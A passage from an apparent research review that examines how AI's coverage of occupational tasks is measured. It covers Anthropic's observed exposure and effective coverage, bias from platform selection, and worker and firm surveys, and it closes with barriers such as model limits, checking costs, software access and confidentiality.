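None of these rules depends on whether Claude did the task well. A conversation in which Claude fails to fix the billing program counts as much as one in which it succeeds. Two months before the March study, Appel and colleagues published a measure that includes success, called effective AI coverage, which they define as the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully. Each task that appears in the chats counts according to Claude's success rate on it, weighted by how long the task takes and how often workers do it. The measure does not halve the weight of collaborative use.

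The success rates come from Claude's own assessment of the transcripts. It rated 67% of all November chats as successful. The rate was 61% for requests to develop and debug software and about 70% for simple tasks such as answering basic questions about products. Using those last two rates, the invented occupation's effective coverage is about 45%, with 24 points from code and 21 from customers' questions. Its observed exposure was 55%, with 40 points from code and 15 from questions. Code contributes fewer points to effective coverage because Claude often fails at it, and questions contribute more because collaboration now counts in full.

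Anthropic reports that, under the same adjustment, data entry keyers and radiologists are much more affected than a simple count of covered tasks would suggest, while teachers and software developers are relatively less affected. The score for radiologists rises because Claude does well on their two main tasks, interpreting images and writing reports on them. The score for microbiologists falls because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory research that takes most of their time. These shifts reflect time weights as well as success rates, because the simple count treats all tasks equally. Observed exposure already includes time weights, so adding success rates to it would probably change the results less.

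The March study gives API records full weight in observed exposure, although Claude judged only 49% of them successful, well below the rate for chats. Appel and colleagues suggest that chats do better because people can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. If so, the March study gives less weight to the kind of use that more often succeeds. The January measure uses only chats, so it doesn't show how far the 70.1% for customer service would fall if failed API requests counted against it.

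Effective coverage also has weaknesses. Appel and colleagues checked Claude's assessments against a human researcher's on only a small set of transcripts, and they aimed only for directional accuracy. People also tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to handle, so a 67% success rate on those tasks is weak evidence of how it would do on feasible tasks that nobody has tried.

Effective coverage also does not measure how many workers use Claude. If a teacher's conversation about a lecture succeeds, the time all teachers spend giving lectures counts toward coverage, weighted by Claude's success rate, even though a person still has to give the lectures. Appel and colleagues concede that in such cases it is unclear how a successful conversation reduces the hours a person works.

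## How Claude's user base shapes the result

Massenkoff and McCrory took all their usage data from Claude, so a task counts toward the red area only if enough people use Claude for it. Claude's users also do not represent the workforce as a whole. The resulting distortion, platform selection, raises the scores of some occupations and lowers those of others.

### Use of other products

In late 2024, only about 12% of Americans who used AI at work used Claude. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), a paper on how platform records distort measures of exposure, takes this figure from a national online survey in which 1,785 people named the AI products they used on the job. People could name several, and 73% named ChatGPT, 46% Gemini, 40% AI features inside other software, and 17% the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Claude's share has probably grown since then, but the March study would still have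 missed most workplace AI use.

Even some use of Claude is probably missing from the data. The study mentions "first-party" API traffic, which normally means requests sent directly to Anthropic, so companies that use Claude through a cloud provider would not appear.

How much this lowers observed exposure depends on what people do with other AI products. If they use ChatGPT mainly for tasks that already pass the minimum in Claude's records, adding ChatGPT's records would hardly change the score. Any increase would come from tasks that people do with AI but seldom bring to Claude.

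Massenkoff and McCrory write that their measure can easily include other usage data. The result would then depend on how they set the minimum number of records a task needs to count as covered. Suppose 200 of Claude's four million records are for a specialized programming task, and another product's 12 million records include 100 more. With a minimum of 100 records, the task is covered either way. But if the minimum stays at the same share of traffic, about 0.0025%, the task needs 400 of the 16 million pooled records and has only 300. Adding a product could therefore lower coverage of the specialized work that Claude's users do most.

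### Whose work the records contain

Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's share of Claude conversations by its share of US employment. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. The shares below come from Anthropic's February 2026 data. "Consumer" refers to the chat application and "enterprise" to the API.

| Occupational group | Share of employment | Share of consumer use | Share of enterprise use | Consumer ratio |
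|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 9.5 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 7.4 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 2.3 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 0.8 |
| Legal | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.8 |
| Business and financial | 6.7% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 0.7 |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.6 |
| Sales | 8.7% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.6 |
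| Food preparation | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| Transportation | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

Yin and Ogut report that the ratio varies 72-fold across the 22 occupational groups. But the shares in their table imply a roughly 400-fold difference between computing and transportation, though rounding makes the transportation figure imprecise.

Because Claude sorts conversations by request rather than by the user's job, the ratios are only indirect evidence of who uses it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement between companies' chat records to this kind of sorting. The consumer shares also include personal chats and coursework, which the March study leaves out. Students' questions may explain part of the high share for education.

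Even so, the imbalance makes the minimum of 100 observations much easier to reach in some groups than in others. If half of the March study's records came from chats and half from the API, the shares in the table imply about 1.7 million records in computer and mathematical work and about 16,000 in legal work. A computing task then reaches the minimum if it makes up one in 17,000 of its group's records, but a legal task has to make up one in 160. Low observed exposure in law could mean that legal workers seldom use AI, or that Claude's records contain too little legal work to show their use of it.

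Heavy use by programmers does not raise measured coverage equally across computer occupations. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, points out that more than 30 occupations, including data scientists, web developers and database architects, have separately worded programming tasks in O\*NET. A request for code could fit many of these tasks, but Anthropic's method generally assigns it to one. The usage is therefore counted toward the occupations whose task wording fits best, and others can stay below the minimum even if their workers write code with Claude every day.

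### Separating who uses Claude from what they use it for

Yin and Ogut model a score based on platform data as a mixture of an occupation's true exposure and two kinds of selection. In a simplified version of their notation, let *q* be the share of working time that a task takes and *τ* how well AI can do it. The occupation's true exposure, *E*, is the sum of *q* × *τ* over its tasks. Platform records instead show *p*, the task's share of the occupation's conversations, and *r*, the ratio from the table above. Leaving out random noise, the platform score is

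*r* × Σ *pτ* = *rE* + *r* × Σ (*p* − *q*)*τ*

The term *rE* multiplies an occupation's true exposure by how common that occupation is on the platform, so it accounts for selection between occupations. The rest is selection within an occupation, which arises when people bring some tasks to the platform more often than their other tasks.

Suppose an occupation has 2% of workers and 6% of conversations, so *r*, the ratio of conversation share to worker share, is 3. Its workers spend half their time drafting documents, which AI can do, and half in meetings, which it can't, so true exposure is 0.5. If 90% of their conversations are about drafting, the platform score is 3 × 0.9, or 2.7. Selection between occupations raises the figure from 0.5 to 1.5, and selection within the occupation adds the other 1.2.

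Reweighting divides the score by *r*, giving 0.9 in this example. This removes the selection between occupations but leaves the score well above the true 0.5. Nobody can yet remove the selection within occupations, because that requires data on how a representative group of workers divides its time among the same tasks that the platforms use.

Yin and Ogut applied this correction to the link that Massenkoff and McCrory found between observed exposure and official projections of job growth. Before reweighting, an occupation with an exposure score one standard deviation higher had projected growth 0.70 percentage points lower over the decade to 2034. After reweighting, the difference was 0.38 points, a drop of 45%. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of nearly 0.2 points. Yin and Ogut treat them as the two ends of a range that contains the true relationship. This assumes that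 selection within occupations distorts the estimate in the same direction as selection between them. They concede that current data can't confirm this assumption.

They also tried to measure how much each kind of selection matters. Across five releases of Claude data, an estimate of AI's effect on employment varied by 0.037 percentage points, and reweighting removed about half of this variation. The rest could come from changes in what people used Claude for or from errors in sorting conversations. But the variation was barely larger than the statistical uncertainty in each estimate, so the one-half figure is only rough.

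### How far the criticism applies to observed exposure

In the March study, more conversations raise an occupation's observed exposure mainly by lifting tasks over the minimum level of use, so exposure does not rise in proportion to conversations. Yin and Ogut instead describe the measure as the 2023 ratings weighted by each occupation's share of conversations, and they rebuilt it that way from successive releases of Claude data.

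Computing's share of the records is about 12 times its share of employment, so a rough correction is to divide its task counts by 12. The roughly 160,000 November observations for correcting software errors would fall to about 13,000, still far above the minimum of 100. Only tasks with between 100 and 1,200 observations would drop out, but there may be many of them because a few tasks take up so much of the traffic. Computing would therefore probably score below 33% in a sample that matched the workforce, though not as low as a twelfth of that.

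Dividing the published scores by *r* therefore corrects too much. Yin and Ogut appear to have done this in the job-growth test, since the highest score in their baseline is 0.745, the published figure for computer programmers. Two occupations could both have an observed exposure of 40%, all from tasks far above the minimum, while one is ten times as common in Claude's records as in the workforce and the other is half as common. Dividing by *r* would change their equal scores to 4% and 80%, a twentyfold difference.

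The reweighted ranking shows signs of this problem. Statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries were among the most exposed occupations before the correction, but customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers came top after it. Cashiers are an odd result for a measure of exposure to language models, but the occupation is very large, and the correction favors occupations with many workers and few conversations. The average score also fell from 0.076 to 0.006. If that score measured coverage, it would mean people use AI for less than 1% of the work in an average occupation. The reweighted score is an index for comparing occupations, so it can't replace the 33% figure.

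Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Reweighting cut the estimated effect of exposure on employment after 2022 by 93%, from 0.139 to 0.010 percentage points. But without the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021, the estimate was only 0.003 points before reweighting, so there was little effect to remove.

Yin and Ogut also replaced observed exposure with scores from other sources and checked whether the same occupations stayed in the most exposed quarter. They measured overlap as the number of occupations in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.28 with Microsoft's Copilot scores and 0.19 with Claude's consumer conversation shares. If platform were the main cause of the mismatch, Claude's data should have matched better than Microsoft's. Much of the mismatch must come from comparing a coverage score with a conversation share.

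Their warning about changes over time is harder to dismiss. When occupations are ranked by their share of Claude conversations, 42% moved to a different quartile between December 2024 and February 2026. Computing's share rose by about four percentage points during the period when Anthropic launched Claude Code, its programming tool, and later fell back. New customers or a new feature can push tasks above or below the minimum even if workers in those occupations haven't changed how much they use AI.

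### A second platform with different users

Data from Microsoft's Copilot provide a partial check, because its users ask for much less help with computing. Tomlinson and colleagues analyzed about 200,000 US conversations with the free Bing version from January to September 2024. Half were chosen at random, and half were conversations in which the user had rated an answer. The most common requests were for help with gathering information and writing.

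The researchers sorted conversations into 332 broad work activities instead of thousands of tasks, and credited each activity to every occupation that involves it. They also separated what the user wanted from what Copilot did. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while Copilot is training someone to use it. An activity had to make up at least 0.05% of use to count. They then adjusted for how often Copilot completed the request and how much of the activity it could help with.

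Yin and Ogut averaged the resulting scores, which range from 0 to 1, by employment. Computer and mathematical occupations score 0.295, sales occupations 0.292, office and administrative work 0.262, and legal work 0.135. Computing barely leads sales here, although it has about seven times as many of Claude's consumer conversations. This suggests that Claude's users are part of the reason computing stands out in the March study. But Tomlinson and colleagues' method would narrow the lead even with identical users, because it counts a single conversation about explaining a product for every occupation that provides information. The Copilot data are also more than a year older.

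The Copilot scores support the general shape of the blue area. Their correlation with the 2023 ratings is 0.73 across individual occupations and 0.91 across broad groups. They can't confirm the size of the coverage gap, because the amount of work that counts as covered depends heavily on the minimum share of Copilot use an activity needs to count. Almost no workers have half their work covered when the minimum is 1%, but almost all do when it is 0.01%. For this reason, Tomlinson and colleagues consider comparisons between occupations much more meaningful than absolute figures.

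The 33% is the kind of absolute figure they avoid. If Claude use were spread evenly over about 18,000 tasks, each would get roughly 0.0056% of the traffic. The March study's minimum is a little under half of an even share, and the Copilot study's is about a sixth of an even share. Neither study has a natural point at which use becomes significant, and a different minimum would change the coverage gap even if both platforms had perfectly representative users.

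### Which way the distortions push

Leaving out other AI products makes the coverage gap look too wide, as long as adding their records would not raise the minimum usage a task needs to count as covered. The error is probably largest for management, finance, sales and legal work. Much of this work is feasible for language models, but these occupations make up a smaller share of Claude's records than of the workforce, so their tasks are less likely to reach the minimum. Part of the gap measured for these occupations may be work that people already do with ChatGPT or with AI features in their office software.

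Claude is popular for programming, so some computing tasks reach the minimum usage to count as covered when they would not in a representative sample. This makes the gap in computing too narrow, as does code that people in other jobs write with Claude. The lack of records from GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT makes the gap too wide, and no available data show which effect is larger. The 61-point gap could therefore overstate or understate the unused potential across all AI products.

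A shortage of records probably doesn't explain the gap in computing. The March study had well over a million records of computing work, yet most of computing workers' time went to tasks that fell below the minimum or that people did only partly with Claude. In law, which had perhaps 16,000 records, a shortage is a serious possibility. Data from other companies are therefore more likely to shrink the gap in law than in computing.

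Selection within occupations could raise or lower measured coverage. Claude's users may bring it the tasks it does best, which concentrates the records on a few tasks and leaves others below the minimum. A representative group of users might spread its requests over more tasks and raise coverage, or it might use AI so little for most tasks that fewer would reach the minimum. Similarly, use within office and administrative work may be concentrated in a few occupations. The group's share of enterprise use is one and a half times its share of employment, but customer service may account for much of that use, which would raise one occupation's score and have little effect on the scores for secretaries or payroll clerks.

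## What surveys of workers show

Surveys can measure what share of workers use AI for a task because they include people who do it without AI, who don't appear in Claude's records. The best independent check on the coverage gap is the most detailed US survey, which covers every generative AI product and, like the March study, uses O\*NET's descriptions of work.

### How the survey works

Bick and colleagues added questions about AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Four waves, from August 2025 to May 2026, included questions about individual tasks. About 5,000 people answered each wave, and almost 14,000 of the respondents across the four waves had jobs. The researchers weighted the answers to match official statistics on demographics, employment and occupation.

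Asking each worker about thousands of tasks would be impractical, so workers typed in their job title and saw the ten most important tasks of their occupation. They ticked the ones they do, 4.7 on average, and those who use generative AI at work then ticked the ones they regularly use it for. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers doing that task who regularly use generative AI for it. These tasks are O\*NET's detailed work activities, which are broader than the tasks in the March study.

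Bick and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because people may not notice AI that runs inside other software. The figures could also be too high, because the respondents come from a paid online panel and may be more comfortable with technology than other workers. But an earlier check found that ChatGPT use in the survey closely matched use in another survey that sampled home addresses at random and included people without internet access.

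### Use is widespread but shallow

By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The table below adds up the distributions that Bick and colleagues published for all four survey waves combined. Larger occupations and more common tasks are weighted more heavily.

| Share of workers using AI | Occupations above this level | Tasks above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 74% |
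| 20% | 81% | 43% |
| 50% | 40% | 3% |
| 70% | 16% | 0% |

The highest adoption rate for any task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. About 60% of the people who design integrated computer systems use AI for that task, as do 55% of those who design websites. Language models handle these tasks well, yet more than a third of the people who do them don't regularly use AI for them.

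Adoption rates are higher for occupations than for tasks because a worker who ticks even one task counts as a user. For example, if an occupation has four tasks and half its workers use AI for each one, its adoption rate is 50% when the same workers use AI for all four, but 94% when use for one task is unrelated to use for the others.

Among computer programmers, 81% use AI for some part of the job. This is close to their observed exposure of 74.5% in the March study, but the survey counts people who use any AI product for any part of the job, not working time. The survey figure could also be off by 15 points, because it probably comes from a few dozen answers at most. The five occupations with rates above 80%, including programmers, make up only 0.8% of the workers in the data, or roughly a hundred people.

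### Where theoretical exposure fails to predict use

Exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, according to Bick and colleagues. Of the three scores based on GPT-4's 2023 ratings, alpha explains 5%, beta 40% and zeta 50%. The highest figure, 53%, comes from a measure that links the abilities required in an occupation to those AI systems have demonstrated. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that measures based on AI's benchmark results predicted adoption better than measures based on patents or measures focused on language models.

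Alpha's poor performance is surprising, because it counts only the tasks that a model can do without added software, and those tasks account for 68% of Claude use. A few very heavily used tasks, such as correcting code, could explain both results, because they would dominate Claude's records but have little effect on a comparison across hundreds of occupations. Zeta's better performance suggests that workers now use AI for much of the work that raters in 2023 thought would need extra software, which gives some support for counting such work in full when measuring theoretical exposure.

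But even when a task is rated fully feasible for AI, most people who do it don't use AI for it. When Bick and colleagues used zeta to predict each task's adoption rate, the highest prediction among the tasks they list was 28%, apparently for tasks rated fully feasible. The lowest was about 9%, so a high rating goes with roughly three times as much use.

Clerical workers use AI much less than their exposure suggests. Zeta predicts that 54% of receptionists use it, but only 8% do. For medical secretaries, the figures are 61% and 17%. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have fewer technical skills, less to gain from working faster, or stricter rules about confidential data.

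Two of the clerical occupations rank near the top in the March study. Customer service representatives have an observed exposure of 70.1% and data entry keyers 67.1%, but only 30% and 27% of them said in the survey that they use AI. Both sets of figures could be right, because a survey of workers misses some automation. When a company's software sends customers' questions straight to Claude, its representatives can truthfully say that they don't use AI.

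Workers in some occupations use AI much more than predicted. Among construction equipment operators, 61% reported using it, compared with a predicted 20%. Among laundry workers, 49% did, compared with a predicted 21%. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers with more autonomy face fewer barriers. But they included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where chance alone can move the result by 20 points, and such occupations will tend to appear among the largest differences.

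In Germany, exposure predicts use even less well. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI's ability to do a task matters less than its comparative advantage, meaning how productive it is for its cost compared with a worker for their pay. AI that does a task well may still go unused because a worker does it better for the money or because the AI is expensive to use. The paper tests this with a representative 2024 survey of German employees, linked to records of their workplaces. Its index of comparative advantage accounts for almost 60% of the variation in adoption across occupations, against 14% for exposure alone, and the two measures differ substantially for about 30% of workers.

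The comparison somewhat favors their index, because they inferred the cost of using AI for each task from how much people were already using it. An index that includes information about adoption should fit adoption better than one that doesn't. Predicting later adoption, or adoption in another country, would be a stronger test.

### When a worker adopts AI

A worker's occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI. To account for differences between people who do the same work, Bick and colleagues assume that worker *i* uses AI for task *t* when the gain is at least as large as that worker's cost of adopting it:

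*g*ₜ ≥ *μ*ₜ + *ξ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *g* is the gain in productivity. The cost has three parts. *μ* is a barrier for everyone who does the task, such as a ban on sharing patient data. *ξ* is the worker's reluctance or lack of skill, whatever the task. *ε* covers the rest; for example, a worker may find AI easy to use for coding but not for brainstorming. The adoption rate is the share of workers whose total cost does not exceed the gain.

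Suppose AI saves an hour a week on a report. Four workers find learning and using it as burdensome as 20, 50, 70 and 120 minutes of work a week, respectively. The first two adopt it, so the adoption rate is 50%. If training then reduces each worker's burden by 15 minutes, the third also adopts it and the rate rises to 75%. Theoretical exposure stays the same because the 2023 raters considered only the time saved.

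The condition can fit any adoption rate because nobody observes the costs directly. It still helps separate the possible reasons for low adoption: the gain may be smaller than the raters thought, the task may have special barriers, or the people who do it may be slow to adopt AI.

The survey suggests that AI use depends a great deal on the individual worker. The task explains 11% of the variation in whether workers use AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to only 13%, but adding the worker's identity raises it to 44%. Part of that increase arises because more than half of workers don't use AI at all and so give the same answer for every task.

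### Does using AI for one task lead to others?

Bick and colleagues propose that experience with AI makes it easier for workers to adopt it for new tasks. Someone who has learned to write good prompts for reports can use the same skill for data analysis. They tested this in three ways.

Workers who were already using AI six months earlier now use it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users of similar age in the same occupation. Experience could explain the difference, but enthusiasts also tend to start early and try AI on many tasks.

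To reduce the influence of workers' own enthusiasm for AI, the researchers then looked at how often other people use AI for each worker's remaining tasks. A worker whose job includes many tasks that people commonly use AI for has more reason to learn it, regardless of enthusiasm. Using only this variation, the researchers estimated that a 10-point increase in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI makes that worker 5 to 7 points more likely to use it for the task in question.

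The same approach suggested that people whose tasks lead them to use AI at work are about 50 percentage points more likely to use it outside work, though the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 13 points. This is some evidence against the rival explanation that a company buying AI for all its staff could cause them to use it for many tasks at once without any learning. A work subscription wouldn't by itself explain use at home.

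The evidence is consistent with learning but does not prove it, because people who like technology may choose jobs in which AI is useful. Bick and colleagues could rule this out only by comparing people within the same detailed occupation. In this comparison, the estimated effect on other tasks fell from between 0.55 and 0.70 to 0.13, with a standard error of 0.34. People in the same occupation do such similar tasks that the comparison cannot distinguish a large effect from none, and the researchers call the estimate unreliable.

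### Why surveys and chat logs disagree

Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with chat records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, after sorting all of them into the same 332 work activities. The survey's shares of AI use by activity had a correlation of 0.34 with Claude's, 0.11 with ChatGPT's and 0.10 with Copilot's. The companies' records were also only weakly correlated with each other, with every correlation below 0.4.

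Some disagreement would remain even with perfect records. The number of chats about a task depends on how much of that work people do, what share of them use AI for it, and how many chats each use takes. If two tasks have the same adoption rate, but one is twice as common and takes three times as many chats per use, it will generate six times as many chats overall.

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the way the companies sort chats. An O\*NET task usually describes both an activity and its purpose, but a chat may show only the activity. For example, when an economics professor asks for help with research data, the right task is researching topics in the professor's field, but a classifier that doesn't know the user's job may choose "analyze data to identify trends," which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

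Tasks with generic descriptions match chats from many occupations. Editing written material accounts for 15% of ChatGPT use, although the occupations that list it as a task employ only 2.4% of workers. In Claude's records, designing computer systems or applications accounts for 16.7% of use, compared with 2.0% in the survey. That activity alone accounts for 61% of the total squared difference between Claude's records and the survey.

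The survey, by contrast, greatly undercounts editing with AI, putting it at just 0.1% of AI use. Workers can tick only the tasks listed for their own occupation, so a lawyer who edits a contract with AI has to report it as some kind of legal work. To some extent, the two sources describe the same work under different names.

The correlation of 0.34 also understates the agreement with the Claude data, because a few very large tasks dominate the calculation. When Bick and colleagues compared only the rank order of the activities, the correlation was 0.57. Rank is more relevant to observed exposure, which depends mainly on whether a task passes a minimum. The study's Claude data come from a March 2025 release that left out employers' accounts, so the comparison doesn't test the newer data behind the 33%.

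The sorting problem probably makes the gap in task coverage look too wide overall. Generic tasks already count as covered, so extra chats don't raise their scores. If the professor's chats counted toward research instead, they might move that task from zero to covered. For occupations that list a generic task, the gap can look too narrow, because chats from people in other occupations can make that task count as covered.

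### Three gaps: tasks, workers and time

People often describe the coverage gap as a shortage of AI users or of hours spent using AI, but these are three separate gaps:

- Task coverage is the share of work that consists of tasks for which at least some people use AI. Observed exposure is a measure of this kind.
- The adoption rate is the share of workers who use AI for their job or for a particular task.
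- Time with AI is the share of working hours during which people are using it.

In the invented occupation from earlier sections, writing code takes 40% of working time. Suppose half the workers use AI for a quarter of their coding time and hand that work over completely. Coding would have a 50% adoption rate and, if it passes the minimum, would add 40 points to task coverage, but workers would be using AI for coding during only 5% of the occupation's total working time (40% × ½ × ¼).

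Task coverage in the survey also depends heavily on how many people must use AI for a task before it counts as covered. Coverage across the workforce is 74% if the minimum is 10% of the people who do the task, 43% if it is 20%, and 3% if it is 50%. The 2023 raters judged 47% to 56% of tasks feasible, so there is no gap in the overall totals with a 10% minimum, but nearly all of it remains with a 50% minimum.

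These percentages can't replace the March figures because the survey uses broader tasks, leaves out less important ones, and counts a task even if workers use AI for only a small part of it. But they suggest that the unused potential comes more from the many people who don't use AI for tasks their colleagues already do with it than from tasks nobody has tried with AI.

Fewer surveys measure how much time workers spend using AI. Bick and colleagues found that average weekly hours of use among people who use AI at work have stayed flat since late 2024, even as more workers started using it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively use AI, but executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. *Low Barriers,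 High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of the nearly 10,000 German employees surveyed use AI tools, but only 20% use them frequently.

People who spend few hours using AI may still have it do a lot of work. Someone who gets a usable report in two minutes spends less time with AI than someone who spends all afternoon going back and forth with a chatbot. An AI agent can also work on a program for hours while the person who gave it the task does something else.

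### What firms report

The Census Bureau asks US employers every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any part of their business. In the survey for the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% said they had, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use it more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated that an average of about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI over the six surveys to early October, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. Rates vary about as much between industries. In May, the rate was 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

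The November figure comes from a reworded question. After an executive order, the bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI," with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The new wording seems to have had little effect, since the rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% in the first one after it.

The share of firms that use AI can differ greatly from the share of workers they employ, because a bakery with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000 in a count of firms. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed a more detailed version of the Census survey from November 2025 to January 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that used it in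 a business function, so some workers must be using it without their company having formally adopted it.

Firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of them use it in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% use it only to help with tasks, not to take them over.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI in the Census survey, and about 41% of workers used it in the survey by Bick and colleagues. The figure was 78% in the third survey, which the Atlanta Fed conducts among senior business leaders. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) attributes the 78% to the Atlanta Fed giving more weight to firms with more employees. But the Census figure is only 32% when weighted the same way, so most of the difference between the two surveys must have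 other causes, such as who answers for the firm and what they count as using AI.

The Census survey and the workers' own answers are also hard to reconcile. Firms where anyone uses AI for work tasks employ 41% of workers, according to Bonney and colleagues. At about the same time, 41% of workers said they used it themselves. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone in those firms uses AI, or if use is unusually high among the government employees and self-employed people whom a survey of employers leaves out. It is more likely that many managers don't know what their staff use, that the online survey overstates use, or both.

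## Why feasible tasks go unused

Massenkoff and McCrory suggest four main reasons why people hardly use Claude for some tasks that a language model could in theory speed up. The model may not be good enough in practice, the law may restrict its use, the task may need special software, or a person may have to check the result. Under the adoption condition in the previous section, each of these either lowers the gain from using AI or raises the cost of adopting it. Massenkoff and McCrory do not estimate how much of the coverage gap each reason explains.

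It is hard to estimate how much of the gap each barrier causes because one task can face several. Suppose that out of 100 unused tasks, 30 lack only the right software, 40 face only a legal restriction, and 30 face both barriers. New software alone would open up 30 tasks and a change in the law alone would open up 40, but the two together would open up all 100. The 30 tasks that need both changes can't be attributed to either barrier alone.

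### The drug-refill example

Massenkoff and McCrory's example of an unused task is "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies." Its 2023 rating is fully exposed, even without added software. They think the rating is correct in theory, but they have never observed Claude doing the task.

All four barriers could apply when a patient asks for more blood-pressure tablets. Someone at the clinic opens the patient's record, checks that the drug and dose are still right, gets approval from someone authorized to prescribe, and sends the order to the pharmacy. Claude could read a pasted record and draft the order, but it can't open the record or contact the pharmacy unless the clinic has connected it to both systems. Privacy rules may forbid staff to paste the record into a chatbot. The person who approves the refill is responsible for any mistake, so they have reason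 to check the details again. Claude could also miss something that isn't in the text it received, such as another doctor's decision to stop the drug.

The rating for refills looks generous, because the same 2023 rubric classed prescribing antibiotics as needing added software, and a refill depends on much the same records. If a routine refill takes three minutes, pasting the record into a chat window and reading the answer could easily take longer than doing it by hand. But the chart most likely counts software-dependent tasks in full, so reclassifying refills would probably not shrink the blue area.

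Missing software and confidentiality are more plausible reasons why nobody uses Claude for refills than the need for human approval. Approval can't explain it alone, because theoretical exposure assumes that a person remains responsible, and a model could prepare the order while a clinician makes the decision. Some clinics may also process refills with another company's AI inside their record system, which would not appear in Claude's data.

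### Model limits and the cost of checking

Model limits differ from the other three barriers because a task that models can't do should not count toward theoretical exposure. But a model often does a task well on some attempts and badly on others. Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). In the tests by Mertens and colleagues, four in ten responses were not usable without edits. A worker who can't tell which answers will be wrong has to check them all.

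Whether AI saves time then depends on checking as well as on the model's success rate. Let *T* be the time a task takes by hand, *p* the time it takes to write the request, *c* the time it takes to check the answer, and *f* the share of answers that fail. If the worker redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time with AI is

*p* + *c* + *fT*

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes by hand, while asking a model for it takes 5 minutes and checking the answer takes 10. If 40% of answers fail and the worker redoes those reports by hand, the average is 39 minutes, a useful saving, but less than half. If 10% fail, the average drops to 21 minutes. But if the worker has to trace every figure to its source and checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 51 minutes even at the 10% failure rate. Better models reduce the failure rate, *f*, but they reduce the checking time, *c*, only if people trust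 them enough to check less or can check their answers more easily.

Some scientists say that checking AI output can take nearly as long as doing the task themselves. In late 2025, Anthropic used a tool powered by Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. Concerns about trust and reliability came up in 79% of the interviews with scientists, according to a summary by Winsome Marketing. Most of the scientists used AI only for literature reviews, coding and writing, rather than for central work such as forming hypotheses. A mathematician said that with the time spent verifying the output, "it basically ends up being the same time." These are impressions rather than timings, and models have improved since.

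Records of Claude use can't show how much people check Claude's work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* treats the 52% of conversations in November 2025 that were collaborative as evidence of oversight, but some of those users only wanted an explanation. Users who hand over a whole task may also check the result carefully after closing the chat.

Companies can also reduce checking by limiting the damage a mistake could do. Fin's *Fill in the blanks* describes how Intercom, which makes customer-service software, approves some code changes without a human reviewer. To qualify, a change must be small, serve a single purpose, come with a switch that turns it off, and stay away from dangerous parts of the code. Code quality at Intercom fell at first, as the company had expected, and then rose. This is one company's account of its own system, and the approach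 suits software better than medicine, where a clinic can't undo a wrong drug that a patient has already taken.

### Software, confidentiality and law

Chatbots still lack software, mainly a connection to a company's own records. Programming shows how much people may use AI once it has that access. Claude Code works directly with a programmer's files, and Anthropic says its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, whereas executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for 1.5 hours a week. Access explains only part of the difference, because people who choose a programming tool usually have a lot of programming to do.

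Giving a model access to records raises the question of who keeps a copy. Some companies use Claude under "zero data retention", an arrangement in which Anthropic does not store their data. But Anthropic says it is difficult to detect misuse, including attacks by criminals using a customer's stolen login details, without monitoring traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise in which the data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers in industries including healthcare, law and finance.

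That much cooperation suggests confidentiality matters to these industries, but the customers were already using Claude, so the announcement provides no evidence of how many companies avoid AI altogether over confidentiality. Bick and colleagues' survey is somewhat more direct. It found that few medical secretaries use AI, but confidentiality was only one of their suggested explanations.

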